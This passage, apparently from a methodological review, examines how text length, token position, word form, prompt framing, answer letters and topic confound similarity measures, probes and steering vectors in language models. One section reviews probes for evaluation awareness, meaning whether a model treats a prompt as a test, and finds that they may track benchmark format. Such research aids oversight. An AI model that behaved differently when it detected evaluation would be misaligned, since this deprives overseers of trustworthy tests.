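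Adding $\mu$ to every row is also a shift, not a linear map. Kornblith and colleagues remove such shifts by centering each column first, but Mitra and Kumar do not mention doing this, and they describe their version as sensitive to shifts. If they didn't center, a large $\mu$ would push every CKA value towards 1. Linear CKA is also mathematically the same as an older measure, the RV coefficient, yet they report a length coefficient of +0.51 for RV and −0.37 for CKA, so they must have processed the data differently for the two.

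CKA also depends on the number of tokens. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, show that the standard version approaches 1 even for random data when there are few examples and many features. For two random matrices with $N$ rows and $P$ columns, their approximation reduces to

$$\frac{P}{P+N+1}.$$

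With 4,096 columns, the random-data formula gives a CKA of 0.999 for three shared tokens and 0.976 for 100. Mitra and Kumar required only three shared tokens, and they take an average CKA of 0.9997 for translations as evidence that the languages converge in Mistral-7B. Unrelated sentences might score nearly as high. The translations' CKA values have a standard deviation of at most 0.001, which leaves hardly any variation for length to explain. The formula is only a rough guide, because real hidden states vary mostly along a few directions, which lowers the CKA expected by chance. Murphy and colleagues recommend a corrected version of CKA and a control with shuffled rows.

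### The same comments at different lengths

Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, provide much better evidence that length itself changes cosines, because they vary length directly. They re-examined an earlier study by Liu of political discussion on Reddit, which reported that conservatives' comments became more alike after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, while liberals' comments changed far less. That study measured similarity as the average cosine between pairs of comments, using mean-pooled vectors from DeBERTa-v3, an encoder not trained to judge sentence similarity.

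Liu and Shu took 20,000 comments of at least 150 words and cut each to its first 10, 20, 40, 80 or 150 words. With DeBERTa, the average cosine rose from 0.904 at 10 words to 0.968 at 150, an increase eight times as large as the reported change among conservatives. Training an encoder for sentence similarity didn't reliably prevent the increase. Of two encoders trained this way, BGE showed a rise from 0.452 to 0.612, while mpnet stayed between 0.125 and 0.151 with no steady trend.

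The DeBERTa result roughly fits the averaging account. If each word is one token, the formula fits the ten-word value with $\kappa\approx1.06$ and then predicts 0.993 at 150 words. The observed value is lower, at 0.968, as expected if tokens in the same comment share a topic, because averaging does not remove what they share. However, truncation removes content as well as words, and the openings of comments may be unusually similar or dissimilar.

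Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, make the same point about varied content. They argue that long texts end up close together because averaging mixes different meanings, not because of length as such. If a text consists of $k$ sentences with unit vectors and an average pairwise cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) of $C$, the average cosine between the pooled vector and its own sentences is

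$$\sqrt{1-\frac{k-1}{k}C}.$$

For ten sentences, this is 0.91 if $C$ is 0.2 and 0.74 if $C$ is 0.5. In a test on groups of ten sentences that were consecutive, non-adjacent or drawn at random from the whole corpus, more varied groups had text vectors further from their sentences, with a rank correlation of 0.88. Averaging can therefore affect two texts of equal length differently, so matching token counts does not fully equalize its effect.

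### A length-only placebo

Liu and Shu tested how much of the published result could come from text length alone. They replaced every comment with a random comment of similar length, drawn from all groups and months together. This placebo keeps each group's distribution of lengths in each month but discards its topics, politics and authors. They then reran the original analysis on the placebo data fifty times.

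On their sample, the gap between the conservative and liberal changes was 0.0089. The placebo produced an average gap of 0.0072, or 81% of that. A second simulation, which cut comments from a single pool to the observed lengths, reproduced 78%. Conservatives' comments had shrunk from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022 and then stabilized. Shorter comments have lower cosines, so the analysis picked up a downward trend, and the end of that trend looked like a sudden rise in similarity. When Liu and Shu compared comments only within bands of similar length, the estimated gap was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero under any of the three encoders.

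Text length also affected the similarity measure on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, but in the opposite direction. After ChatGPT's release, answers on two technical sites grew longer, from 103 to 109 words on one and from 95 to 110 on the other. DeBERTa's average cosine rose by about 1.6 standard deviations on each site, but the placebo rose more, by 1.9 and 2.1.

### Centering and renormalization

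Subtracting the corpus average did not remove the dependence on length. With centered DeBERTa vectors, the average cosine was 0.337 at ten words, 0.026 at forty and 0.321 at 150. Very short and very long comments each have their own offset from the overall average, so comments at the same extreme have similar vectors.

Centering can also reverse a real effect if the researcher then rescales every vector to length 1. Liu and Shu showed this with 293 short stories from a randomized experiment by Doshi and Hauser (2024), in which some writers received ideas from a language model. Stories by writers who received one idea were more alike than stories by writers who received none, including when compared using the raw vectors of all three encoders. After centering and rescaling, the assisted stories looked less alike than the unassisted ones with all three encoders.

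For example, suppose two thirds of the stories are assisted. After centering, each assisted story has a shared offset of −1 plus an individual part of length 2, and each unassisted story has a shared offset of 2 plus an individual part of length 3. The assisted stories are less spread out, but they have a lower average cosine. The average cosine within a group is the squared length of the shared offset divided by the total squared length, which is 1/(1+4) = 0.20 for assisted stories and 4/(4+9) = 0.31 for unassisted ones. The assisted stories appear less alike because they make up most of the corpus, so their shared offset from the corpus average is smaller. Centering doesn't change average squared distances, so they avoid this problem. Liu and Shu recovered the original effect with a distance-based measure.

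### Programming languages at matched lengths

*Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy, 2026) re-examines whether one programming language is central, controlling for both length and anisotropy. It uses 7,735 solutions in 11 languages, whose average lengths range from about 280 characters in Python to 1,700 in Rust. Before length matching, pairs of languages that differed more in length had lower cosines, with rank correlations of 0.24 to 0.49 in absolute value. The cosine between a language and English problem descriptions correlated much more strongly with code length, with maximum correlations across layers of 0.88 in CodeLlama and 0.96 in Qwen2.5-Coder. These correlations rest on only 11 languages, which differ in style as well as length.

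They then kept only solutions of 200 to 800 characters and centered the vectors. No language was central to the others in all three models. Ruby, Kotlin, Python and JavaScript were the closest to English, while Java, C, C++ and Go were the furthest. Length is unlikely to explain this ranking, because C++ was among the furthest from English even though its solutions were the shortest in the matched set, averaging 371 characters.

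After centering, each programming language's average is its difference from the average of all the code, so comparing the languages means comparing pooled differences. These differences still have a clear structure when the texts are of similar length. For example, the differences for Python and Ruby consistently point in similar directions.

### From cosines to difference vectors

If Mitra and Kumar's model were exactly right, length would not bias a difference in means. The expected value of the pooled vector is $\mu$ at any length, so subtracting the average of the long texts from the average of the short ones leaves only noise:

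$$\mathbb{E}[\bar x-\bar y]=0,\qquad \mathbb{E}\|\bar x-\bar y\|^2=\sigma^2 d\left(\frac1m+\frac1n\right).$$

With enough texts, the noise would average out. A dependence of cosines on length is therefore not evidence that a concept vector contains length.

It becomes relevant if the researcher scales each pooled vector to length 1 before averaging. Longer texts then have a larger component along $\mu$, and the difference in means contains

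$$\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\kappa/m}}-\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\kappa/n}}\right)\frac{\mu}{\|\mu\|}.$$

For texts of 100 and 50 tokens, the coefficient is 0.10 if $\kappa$ is 41 but only 0.005 if $\kappa$ is 1. Leaving the vectors at their original length avoids this.

Real hidden states also violate the model because their average depends on position. For example, first tokens have massive activations. Liu and Shu's U-shaped curve is further evidence of this dependence. If length changed only the amount of noise, then given the raw cosines they report, scaling the vectors to unit norm would produce centered cosines below 0.02 at both ten and 150 words. The observed values are above 0.3, so the average vector must also change with length, and a difference between short and long comments would include that change. However, DeBERTa uses bidirectional attention, so the size of the effect may not be the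 same in the decoder-only models that most concept vectors come from.

How much of a difference vector reflects text length depends on the texts. Liu and Shu also measured the squared distance between the average left-wing and right-wing comment, which is the squared length of a difference in means. In the conservative forum, it fell from 0.0145 in 2019 to 0.0018 in 2022. A placebo with each side's mix of comment lengths gave less than 0.001 in every year. Comment length could therefore account for at most 7% of the squared distance in 2019, but up to about half in 2022, when the political difference was much smaller.

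Hidden states can also encode length without any averaging. *How Much is Left?* found that a linear probe can predict a model's remaining output length from its hidden states, and that adding the corresponding direction makes answers longer or shorter.

*How Much is Left?* (2026) does not show that models normally use this direction, but a concept vector that overlaps with it could change the length of a model's answers along with their tone.

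### Classes that differ in length

Length alone can separate two sets of texts almost perfectly. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) computed the difference in mean last-token hidden states between reasoning and factual questions in Qwen3-0.6B. The first version compared mathematics problems with short trivia questions, and token count alone classified them with an accuracy of about 0.965. Pairing questions of nearly equal length left only 20 examples, so Nabi added two more datasets and balanced the classes within bands ten tokens wide, which gave 400 examples.

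Predictions from length alone then had an accuracy of 0.65, while the difference in means reached 0.9975. Length therefore cannot explain most of the vector's success, but vocabulary might. A classifier that used only word frequencies reached 0.96, since mathematics problems and trivia questions use different words at any length.

*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) also compares a probe with prompt length alone as predictors of whether a model's code will pass its tests. The probe has an AUROC of 0.881, against 0.657 for prompt length. The researchers also removed from each coordinate the part that a linear fit on prompt length $n$ could predict. With mean pooling, such a fit would miss part of the first token's effect, because that effect is proportional to $1/n$ rather than $n$.

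Varying length by changing the prompt can introduce a new confound. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026) examines a score from attention heads that is supposed to track unfair answers. Length and unfairness were almost inseparable in the original data, so the researchers prompted the model for answers of different lengths. Across all the prompts, the score had a correlation of −0.758 with length, which seemed to confirm their prediction that it tracked length. But the score was high for two prompts whose answers averaged about 10 and 384 tokens, and low for a third whose answers averaged about 165. A length direction could not produce this pattern. The choice of prompt explained 63.5% of the variation in the score.

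### Measuring the length component

Liu and Shu's placebo could measure the length component of a concept vector directly. For an anger vector $v$, a researcher would replace every angry and every calm text with a random neutral text of the same token count, drawing both sets of replacements from one pool. The difference in means between the replacements, averaged over many draws, gives a vector $v_{\text{len}}$ that contains only the effect of the mismatch in length. The share of $v$ that this accounts for is

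$$\frac{v\cdot v_{\text{len}}}{\|v\|^2}.$$

In the earlier first-token example, $v$ is (50, 2) and $v_{\text{len}}$ is (50, 0), so the share is 99.8%. With few texts, sampling noise inflates $\|v\|^2$, so the estimate would be too low.

Checking coordinates one at a time can miss a direction that correlates strongly with length. Foland (2025), in *An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization*, found that no coordinate of a small sentence encoder had a correlation above 0.45 with the relative length of a paraphrase, and concluded that length was unlikely to affect cosines much. But if 100 coordinates each had a correlation of 0.2 with length and independent noise, their sum would have a correlation of 0.90 with length.

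The placebo depends on the assumption that length has the same effect in angry text as in neutral text. To test this, a researcher could write each passage in four versions (short and angry, short and calm, long and angry, long and calm) and build one anger vector from the short versions, one from the long versions and one from the short angry and long calm versions. If length hardly matters, the cosines between these vectors should be about as high as split-half agreement allows. The third vector should also give long angry texts higher scores than short calm ones, whereas a vector that only detected length would give them lower scores. Ideally, the researcher would lengthen the texts in several ways, such as adding neutral sentences or rewriting the whole passage, to avoid confounding length with the method of lengthening.

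The closest existing measurement is the earlier comparison by Said and colleagues, who found that a Yoruba sentiment vector was almost parallel to a direction for message length. But they used one early layer of one model, and other researchers mostly take steering vectors from later layers.

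## Experiments on position, wording and answer format

The four-version design described above for text length works for any surface feature. Researchers cross the feature with the concept, or change one while holding the other fixed, and check which of them the vectors track. They have done this for the position of content in a text, word choice, prompt framing, the letters of multiple-choice answers and topic. Few of these experiments used mean-pooled differences, so some of the results apply to such differences only indirectly.

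### Position

*Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings* (Luo, Kulmizev and Mao, 2020) linked BERT's outlier coordinates to position before Puccetti and colleagues linked them to token frequency. Coordinate 557 had the smallest value in 96.6% of BERT's hidden states, and it is also extreme in the vector that BERT adds to the first token to mark its position. To test the link, Luo and colleagues trained two copies of RoBERTa, one with position vectors and one without. Only the copy with position vectors developed an outlier. Both copies had the same training text and layer normalization, so neither is enough to produce outliers. But the copy without position vectors was also a far worse language model, which may be why it had no outliers. Its perplexity (a measure of prediction error) was 354, compared with 4.3 for the other copy.

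They also trained a linear probe to predict each token's position, and the outlier coordinate contributed more to the prediction than other coordinates did. This is only weak evidence that the outlier encodes position, because the probe had no constant term, and a large, nearly constant coordinate could have served as one without containing any information about position.

When Luo and colleagues set the outliers to zero, mean-pooled vectors matched human judgments of sentence similarity better. On one benchmark, the rank correlation rose from 0.59 to 0.63 for BERT and from 0.57 to 0.61 for RoBERTa. The performance of sentiment classifiers trained on these vectors hardly changed, as expected if the outliers are nearly constant.

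In *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models*, Lee, Goel and Ramchandran (2024) inserted meaningless filler at the beginning, middle or end of a document and measured the cosine between the new vector and the original. In models with rotary position encoding, which Llama also uses, filler a fifth as long as the document lowered the cosine to 0.819 at the beginning but only to 0.968 at the end. The filler was the same in both places, so its content cannot explain the gap. But filler at the beginning also moves all the real text to later positions. Lee and colleagues also shortened documents that exceeded a model's length limit by removing text from the end, so filler at the beginning could push real text out, while filler at the end might itself be cut.

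They also shuffled the sentences of each document and estimated how much each sentence contributed to the document's vector. Earlier sentences still contributed more, so the effect can't be explained by writers putting important material first. But the effect was small. The correlation between position and contribution was between −0.08 and −0.13, so position explained less than 2% of the variation.

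In a decoder-only model, changing the token at position $t$ can alter only the hidden states from $t$ onwards, which make up $n-t+1$ of the $n$ states in the average. In a 400-token letter, changing the first token can alter all 400 states, while changing the last can alter only one. If angry letters open with an insult and polite ones end with thanks, the pooled difference may reflect the insult much more than the thanks. Placing the same angry sentence at the beginning, middle and end of otherwise identical letters would show how much its position affects the pooled difference.

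### Word form and word meaning

Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, asked whether two uses of a word have similar activations because they share a meaning or because they share a spelling. They crossed the two factors, using 407 words with clearly distinct senses. "Bank" in a sentence about lenders and "bank" in one about rivers share only the form, while "bank" and a synonym share only the meaning. They compared the two with the ratio

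$$R_{\text{lex}}=\frac{S_{\text{form}}-S_{\text{meaning}}}{S_{\text{both}}-S_{\text{neither}}},$$

where each $S$ is the average similarity of pairs that share the thing named. A positive value means that form produces more overlap than meaning.

Shared form produced more overlap than shared meaning in all nine models, from 110 million to 70 billion parameters. In LLaMA-2-70B, the average cosine was 0.117 for the same word in different senses and 0.076 for different words with the same sense, and $R_{\text{lex}}$ was 0.45. The design rules out the explanation that two uses of a word look alike because their meanings are related. But it is somewhat biased towards form, because two uses of "bank" have exactly the same form, while synonyms rarely mean exactly the same thing.

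Ait Hou and Hwa measured activity inside the feed-forward blocks at a single word, rather than pooled hidden states. In GPT-2 the ratio fell from 0.74 to 0.29 with depth. The token embeddings alone gave ratios of 0.71 to 0.88 across models, well above those in GPT-2's later layers, so information about word form may just enter with the embeddings and then fade. Ait Hou and Hwa argue, however, that the effect does not simply come from the embeddings.

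They also built difference vectors for word form by subtracting the average activation for a word's synonyms from the average for the word. Removing the 20 main directions of these differences reduced the gap between shared form and shared meaning by 37% to 51%, and removing 50 reversed it. So if "furious" occurs in half of the angry texts and none of the calm ones, the difference in means may well contain a direction for that word.

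One way to avoid this is to leave the word out. In *AutoLexSteer*, Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026) built a vector from "treasury" to "bank" using lists of clues for a guessing game. The clues for "bank" might be "money, finance, teller, account", and those for "treasury" might be "money, finance, bonds, reserve". Neither list contains the answer, and their lengths may differ by at most two tokens. Averaged over 15 target words, the vectors scored 1.28 out of 2 for moving sentence completions towards the target. The difference between the two words' embeddings scored 0.43, although the researchers applied it at the layer and strength they had chosen for the clue vectors. The clue vectors cannot come from the target word's presence in the input, but they could still encode that the model is about to output that word, because the researchers recorded the last hidden state before the guess.

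### The framing of a prompt

Several studies have looked for a direction that represents whether a model treats a prompt as a test. A common method subtracts the average hidden state for prompts that look like ordinary use from the average for prompts that announce an evaluation. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) examines how much this vector depends on the wording of the announcement. Noël wrote six evaluation framings and six deployment framings, put the same task text in each, and computed a mean-pooled difference for each of the 36 pairs in ten models.

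Vectors built from the same pair of framings on separate halves of the tasks had an average cosine of 0.9995. Vectors from different pairs had an average cosine of only 0.37, even though some of them shared a framing. Noël attributes 27% of the variance to a component common to all the vectors, 40% to the evaluation framing and 32% to the deployment framing. This implies a cosine of about 0.27 between vectors that share neither framing.

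The task text was identical, so its content cannot explain the disagreement, and the near-perfect agreement within each pair rules out sampling noise. Last-token pooling gave almost the same result (0.35 between pairs), so the framing words did not dominate merely because the average included them. High split-half agreement did not show that the vector had the intended meaning, as with the earlier Yoruba vector that encoded message length. A single task recovered a pair's vector with a cosine of 0.99, so more tasks would not have helped, but more framings would. The shared 27% may represent evaluation, but the experiment doesn't test that.

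The choice of deployment framing also changed the relationship between model size and detection score. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between the two was +0.94, −0.02 and −0.82 when the same evaluation framing was paired with three different deployment framings.

Weak baselines can hide this kind of problem. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reports an AUROC of 0.816 for its probe, compared with 0.584 for prompt length and 0.598 for the number of special characters, and concludes that the probe had learned meaningful features. Noël trained a classifier on word counts alone and reached 0.993 on the same test set. That classifier had an advantage because it learned from labeled examples of the test set and the probe did not. Still, its score shows that almost any direction correlated with the prompts' wording or source could score well.

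*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) varied evaluation and format independently. Devbunova trained a standard probe on last-token hidden states from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and it learned to tell benchmark questions from chat messages of similar length. Another model then rewrote the chat messages as benchmark questions, for example with four answer options, and the probe classified 94.5% of these as evaluations. When the rewriting made the messages formal and academic but left them as free text, the probe classified about 0% as evaluations. The layout of benchmark questions therefore very likely explains the probe's original success, since length and formal tone do not.

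Training on all four combinations reduced the error on rewritten messages to 7.2%. Devbunova concludes that the probe had learned the underlying concept. But each combination came from its own source. The informal "evaluations" were opening lines from a dialogue dataset, and the rewritten messages all came from one model. A probe could label all four correctly by recognising the sources, even on the held-out examples, because they came from the same sources. Testing the probe on examples from a fifth source would be better.

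### How a vector can encode "A" and "B"

Multiple-choice answers seem to solve many of these problems, because the two texts in a pair differ by only one letter. But that letter is then part of the difference. In Contrastive Activation Addition, the researcher records the hidden state at the answer letter. Suppose the letters contribute $u_A$ and $u_B$ to this state, the behaviour contributes $c$ to the difference, and a share $p$ of the questions have the desired answer at A. Then the average difference is

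$$v=c+(2p-1)(u_A-u_B).$$

The whole letter difference remains if the desired answer is always A, and it cancels if the answer is A exactly half the time. A small imbalance can matter a great deal, because the texts themselves differ in their letters. For example, with $p=0.6$, a letter difference of length 10 and a perpendicular behaviour component of length 1, the resulting vector has a letter component of 2 and a behaviour component of 1, so its cosine with the behaviour direction is only 0.45.

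*Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) describes using full written answers instead. These have no single answer token, so the researcher has to pool over the whole answer, and differences in length and wording return.

Answer letters can affect a difference vector even if both texts contain the same letters, because the hidden state just before the answer contains information about which letter the model is about to output. If "taboo" is always option A and "expected" is always option C, the vector from "taboo" to "expected" may also encode the difference between the letters A and C.

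### Changing the letters after building the vector

Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, tested this with judgments about social norms. Each contrast pair has the same setting and behaviour but a different detail. For example, cooking on a boat is taboo for the ship's engineer and expected of the chef. The prompt lists the options A (taboo), B (normal) and C (expected) and ends with "Answer:". Gao and colleagues recorded the hidden state at that point and computed differences in means for three contrasts (taboo to normal, taboo to expected and normal to expected) in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

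They then froze the vectors and reassigned the letters. If A now means "expected" and C means "taboo", a vector should raise A if it encodes "expected", but still raise C if it encodes the letter C. For each assignment, they measured how much steering raised the target relative to the starting point, once by the original letters and once by the current meanings. They subtracted the effect of random vectors of the same length to rule out a general sensitivity to steering. The effects below are changes in log odds, so a change of 3 multiplies the odds by about 20.

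| Meaning of A / B / C in the test | Effect by original letter | Effect by current meaning |
|---|---|---|
| taboo / normal / expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| taboo / expected / normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| normal / taboo / expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| expected / normal / taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |
| normal / expected / taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| expected / taboo / normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |

Under the original assignment, the two explanations predict the same result, so the large effect of 4.63 cannot distinguish them. Under every other assignment, the original letters had a larger effect than meaning did. The largest remaining effect of meaning, 2.18, occurs where "taboo" keeps the letter A. Two of the three contrasts start from "taboo", so a vector that only lowered A would produce some of this effect.

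The letters A, B and C always appeared in the same rows in this test, so the vectors might have encoded "third row" rather than "C". Gao and colleagues therefore crossed the six assignments with six row orders and three sets of labels (A/B/C, X/Y/Z and 1/2/3). Counting C, Z and 3 as equivalent, the effect by original label was larger than the effect by original row in every model. It also exceeded the effect by meaning in three models, but in Qwen meaning had the larger effect. New label sets weakened the label effect considerably. In Mistral it fell from 4.68 with A/B/C to 0.97 with X/Y/Z and 0.32 with 1/2/3, so much of it was tied to the actual letters.

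Without steering, the models' average accuracy was only 47% to 51%, where guessing would give 33%, so they may not have understood the new assignments. But steering still favored the original labels in the pooled results for the 309 pairs that models had answered correctly under all six assignments.

### Where the letters enter

The main experiment used a layer about three quarters of the way through each model. When Gao and colleagues repeated it at a layer halfway through, with vectors of the same length, the effect by meaning was larger than the effect by letter. By 62.5% of the way through, the effect by letter was larger.

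Recording the hidden state at the end of the scenario, before the question and options, removed 98% of the letter effect. However, the effect by meaning, already small on this probability scale, fell from 0.017 to 0.007, so the resulting vector did not control the judgment.

To find the part of the vector that directly affects the choice of letter, they also computed the directions in which a small change to the hidden state most alters the model's preference between letters. They then split the vector into a part within those directions and a remainder. The first part had 15.4% of the vector's squared length but accounted for 96.3% of the letter effect, while the remainder accounted for 1.0%. Removing the first part did not increase the effect by meaning. A confound can therefore make up a small share of a vector's squared length and still account for nearly all of steering's effect.

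The result does not hold everywhere. On MNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the original letters won in three models and meaning won in Qwen. On Social Chemistry 101, where the labels are "bad", "ok" and "good", meaning won under all five new assignments when averaged over models. That experiment differed in several ways, including that it used roughly middle layers in three of the four models. The choice of layer may explain part of the exception, since meaning also won at half depth on the norms data, but Gao and colleagues did not isolate the layer's effect.

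Building the vector under all six assignments and averaging greatly reduced the problem, as the formula for $p$ suggests. Meaning then had a larger effect than letters in three models, while letters still had a slightly larger effect in Mistral. Averaging reduced the vector's effect under the original letters from 4.62 to 1.26, but increased it from 2.85 to 3.91 when the model had to answer in words. The letter tests used only the assignments from which the vector was built, though the result with answers in words is some evidence that it generalizes.

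A vector whose effect on multiple-choice answers does not depend on the answer letters can still have no clear effect on free text. Gao and colleagues also tested published Contrastive Activation Addition vectors in two Llama 2 models. Swapping the letters A and B hardly changed the effects of the hallucination and refusal vectors, so the letters do not explain those effects. But the refusal vector strongly raised the multiple-choice score for refusing without clearly affecting refusal in written answers (−0.13 on a scale from 0 to 10).

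### Answer labels and question formats

Answer words can cause the same problem as answer letters. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* describes vectors that separate a model's successes from its failures but mostly encode the answer. Its main example is Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which answered "entailment" to every question. That answer was correct when the question was whether "Alice is a friend of Bob" entails "Bob is a friend of Alice", but wrong when it was whether "Alice is married to Bob" entails "Alice is married to Alice".

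Steering raised accuracy on the second kind of question to 100%. But when the researchers applied the same vector to questions that the model already answered correctly, accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, because the model now answered "contradiction" to many valid inferences. This rules out a general repair of the model's logic. Adding a constant directly to the score of the word "contradiction" had much the same effect on other reasoning tasks. Standard checks for side effects on unrelated tasks, such as trivia questions, would not detect the problem, because "contradiction" is not one of the possible answers.

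Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, varied the format of the whole question. They used seven relations, such as "antonym" and "plural", and showed models examples of each in English, in another language and as multiple-choice questions. They computed two kinds of vectors from the last token, both sums of attention-head outputs rather than differences. Function vectors use the heads that most help the model give the right answer. Concept vectors use the heads whose outputs are most similar for the same relation across formats.

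Function vectors for the same relation were nearly perpendicular when one came from open questions and the other from multiple-choice ones. Function vectors from the same format were very similar even for different relations, with an average cosine of 0.90 in Llama 3.1 70B. The five highest-ranked heads of the two kinds did not overlap in any of the four models.

Concept vectors clustered by relation, partly because the researchers chose the heads for that property. Steering was a more independent test. In one example, the model had to continue "salty" with either its French translation or its English antonym. Function vectors for "antonym" from English questions raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. Those from French questions raised parts of French words instead, and those from multiple-choice questions raised an opening bracket by 53 points. Concept vectors from the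 same three sources raised "sweet" by 49, 54 and 35 points, respectively. In general, concept vectors had weaker effects than function vectors when the source questions and the test prompt had the same format, but more consistent effects when the formats differed.

This shows that a vector can cause the right answer without representing the relation independently of format. It does not directly show that differences between vectors have the same flaw. If each function vector is the sum of a format part and a relation part, subtracting two vectors from the same format would cancel the format part. A difference in means could still include format if one set of texts contains more multiple-choice questions than the other.

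### Topic and style

Topic is especially difficult to separate from style, because people write differently about different things. Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Style or Content?*, used English Bible translations, which have the same content in different styles. They varied how many passages the styles shared in the training data, using the measure

$$\alpha=1-\frac{I(C;S)}{H(S)},$$

where $C$ is the passage, $S$ is the style, $H(S)$ is the uncertainty about the style and $I(C;S)$ is how much knowing the passage reduces it. If $\alpha$ is 0, no passage appears in more than one style, so the passage gives the style away. If $\alpha$ is 1, every passage appears in every style and reveals nothing.

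A RoBERTa classifier trained on two translations with no shared passages was right 94.9% of the time on similar test data. When the test passages appeared in both styles, accuracy fell to 55.3%, barely better than guessing. Similarity between the styles cannot explain this drop, because a classifier trained with every passage in both styles scored between 85.9% and 88.6% under all conditions. Training with partial overlap ($\alpha=0.4$) also helped, giving 75.5% on the fully shared test.

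Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a whole model, so their percentages do not apply to difference vectors, but the same design would work for difference vectors too. With $\alpha=1$, the texts form contrast pairs, so subtracting their activations cancels anything that depends only on the passage.

*Sampling Reveals Style* (2026), which has weaker controls, looks for the main directions of variation among 30 texts. A language model labeled these directions mostly as length and vocabulary in a separate text encoder's vectors, but found formality and sarcasm in the generating model's own hidden states. This suggests that style is more accessible in hidden states. However, the two sets of vectors come from different models, and the labels don't rule out that length and vocabulary also change along the "formality" direction.

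*Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?* (2026) reports that vectors for different aspects of an author's style share a component and also have parts specific to each aspect. The shared component could be the author's general style, or it could come from using the same comparison set for every vector, as in the earlier example of "anger minus neutral" and "joy minus neutral". Rebuilding each vector with a different comparison set on the same topics would help distinguish these explanations.

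## Comparisons of pooling rules for detecting concepts

The experiments above mostly fixed the pooling rule and varied the texts. In PoolBench, Agarwal instead compared nineteen pooling rules on the same texts, models and layers. Most of the rules scored about the same. The way Agarwal collected the texts affected the scores much more than the choice of rule did.

### The benchmark and its scores

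PoolBench contains 37,693 passages from 20 public datasets and covers 17 concepts, such as toxicity, hedging and academic tone. Most passages have 300 to 500 tokens. Each concept has about 700 positive and 700 negative passages for computing the scores, plus about 300 of each for other checks. Agarwal tested Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, using the layer of each model where mean pooling worked best.

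For seven concepts, Agarwal made the negative passages by rewriting the positive ones to remove the concept, for example by replacing hedged wording with assertive wording. The two versions differ in length by at most 25 tokens. For the other ten concepts, the negatives are separate passages, often from a different source. For academic tone, for example, the positives are abstracts of scientific papers and the negatives are Reddit posts.

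| Pooling rule | AUROC, averaged over concepts and models |
|---|---|
| Average of the means of four chunks | 0.780 |
| Mean of all tokens | 0.770 |
| Mean weighted by attention received | 0.770 |
| One random token | 0.765 |
| Last token | 0.764 |
| Mean of the last four tokens | 0.760 |
| Mean that gives common words less weight | 0.606 |
| First token | 0.502 |

The first token scores at chance because it is the same start marker in every passage. The top-scoring rules differ only slightly. Agarwal designed the benchmark to detect differences of at least 0.05 for a single concept. Averages over 17 concepts are more precise, and Agarwal treats differences above about 0.015 as reliable. The winning rule beats the last token by 0.016, barely above that threshold, while mean pooling beats the last token by 0.006, which is too small to be reliable.

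Agarwal's rank test leads to a similar conclusion. It counts two rules as different if their average ranks are at least 8.07 places apart. The last token therefore counts as different from the winner, which is 8.4 places ahead, but not from mean pooling, which is 6.2 ahead. The test also leaves out six concepts that failed a linearity check. These include toxicity, sentiment, deference and frustration, which are among the concepts where the choice of pooling rule could have made the most difference.

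The winning rule is almost identical to mean pooling. It splits a passage into four roughly equal chunks, averages the tokens in each, then averages the four results. If the chunks are the same size, this is the ordinary mean. A 401-token passage gives chunks of 101, 101, 101 and 98 tokens, so each token in the last chunk counts about 3% more than each of the others. For one concept in Gemma, the rule scores 0.53 and mean pooling scores 0.42, a gap that such a small change could hardly explain. The code may therefore differ from the published definition, and the result is not a good reason to prefer this rule to the plain mean. The random-token rule has a similar problem. In Llama, its scores are within 0.01 of mean pooling's on nearly every concept, which would be remarkable for a single token.

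Agarwal also compared four ways of turning pooled vectors into a direction, averaging over all the pooling rules. The difference in means scored 0.737, logistic regression 0.731, the first principal component 0.706 and representation engineering (RepE) 0.591. The gap of 0.147 between the best and worst methods is nine times the gap between the best pooling rule and last-token pooling, but most of it comes from RepE's low score. The scores for the difference in means and logistic regression are as close as those for mean pooling and last-token pooling.

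It is unclear which method produced the scores for the pooling rules. Agarwal says they come from a logistic probe trained on the pooled vectors. But the nineteen scores average 0.7373, exactly the figure for the difference in means, while the figure for logistic regression is lower. The averages for Llama and Gemma also match the difference in means to four decimals. The scores therefore probably measure how well the difference vector itself separates the passages. That is more useful for judging pooled differences, but it would mean that a low score does not show that the hidden states lack the concept. In the Yoruba experiment described earlier, for example, a trained classifier detected sentiment even where the difference in means was unstable.

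### Effects of source and rewriting

The easiest concepts are planning, depression, code documentation and bureaucratic language, which average between 0.94 and 0.96 even with the weak pooling rules included. With mean pooling, academic tone and bureaucratic language score above 0.999 in Llama. The positives for bureaucratic language are bills from the US Congress and the negatives are Yelp reviews, so almost any direction related to topic, vocabulary or layout would separate them. Agarwal argues that drawing each concept's examples from several sources prevents a probe from learning the source, but this only works if each source supplies both positives and negatives.

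One of the pooling rules provides direct evidence of this problem. Agarwal defines two rules as the first hidden state, yet they score 0.50 and 0.66. The lower-scoring rule probably uses the start marker, and the higher-scoring rule probably uses the first real token. Since a token cannot attend to later ones, the higher-scoring rule would only have access to the start of a passage. It still scores 0.99 for depression and 1.00 for planning in both Llama and Gemma. One word is not enough to tell whether a passage is about planning, so the positive and negative passages must begin differently, perhaps because of how the datasets were formatted or cleaned.

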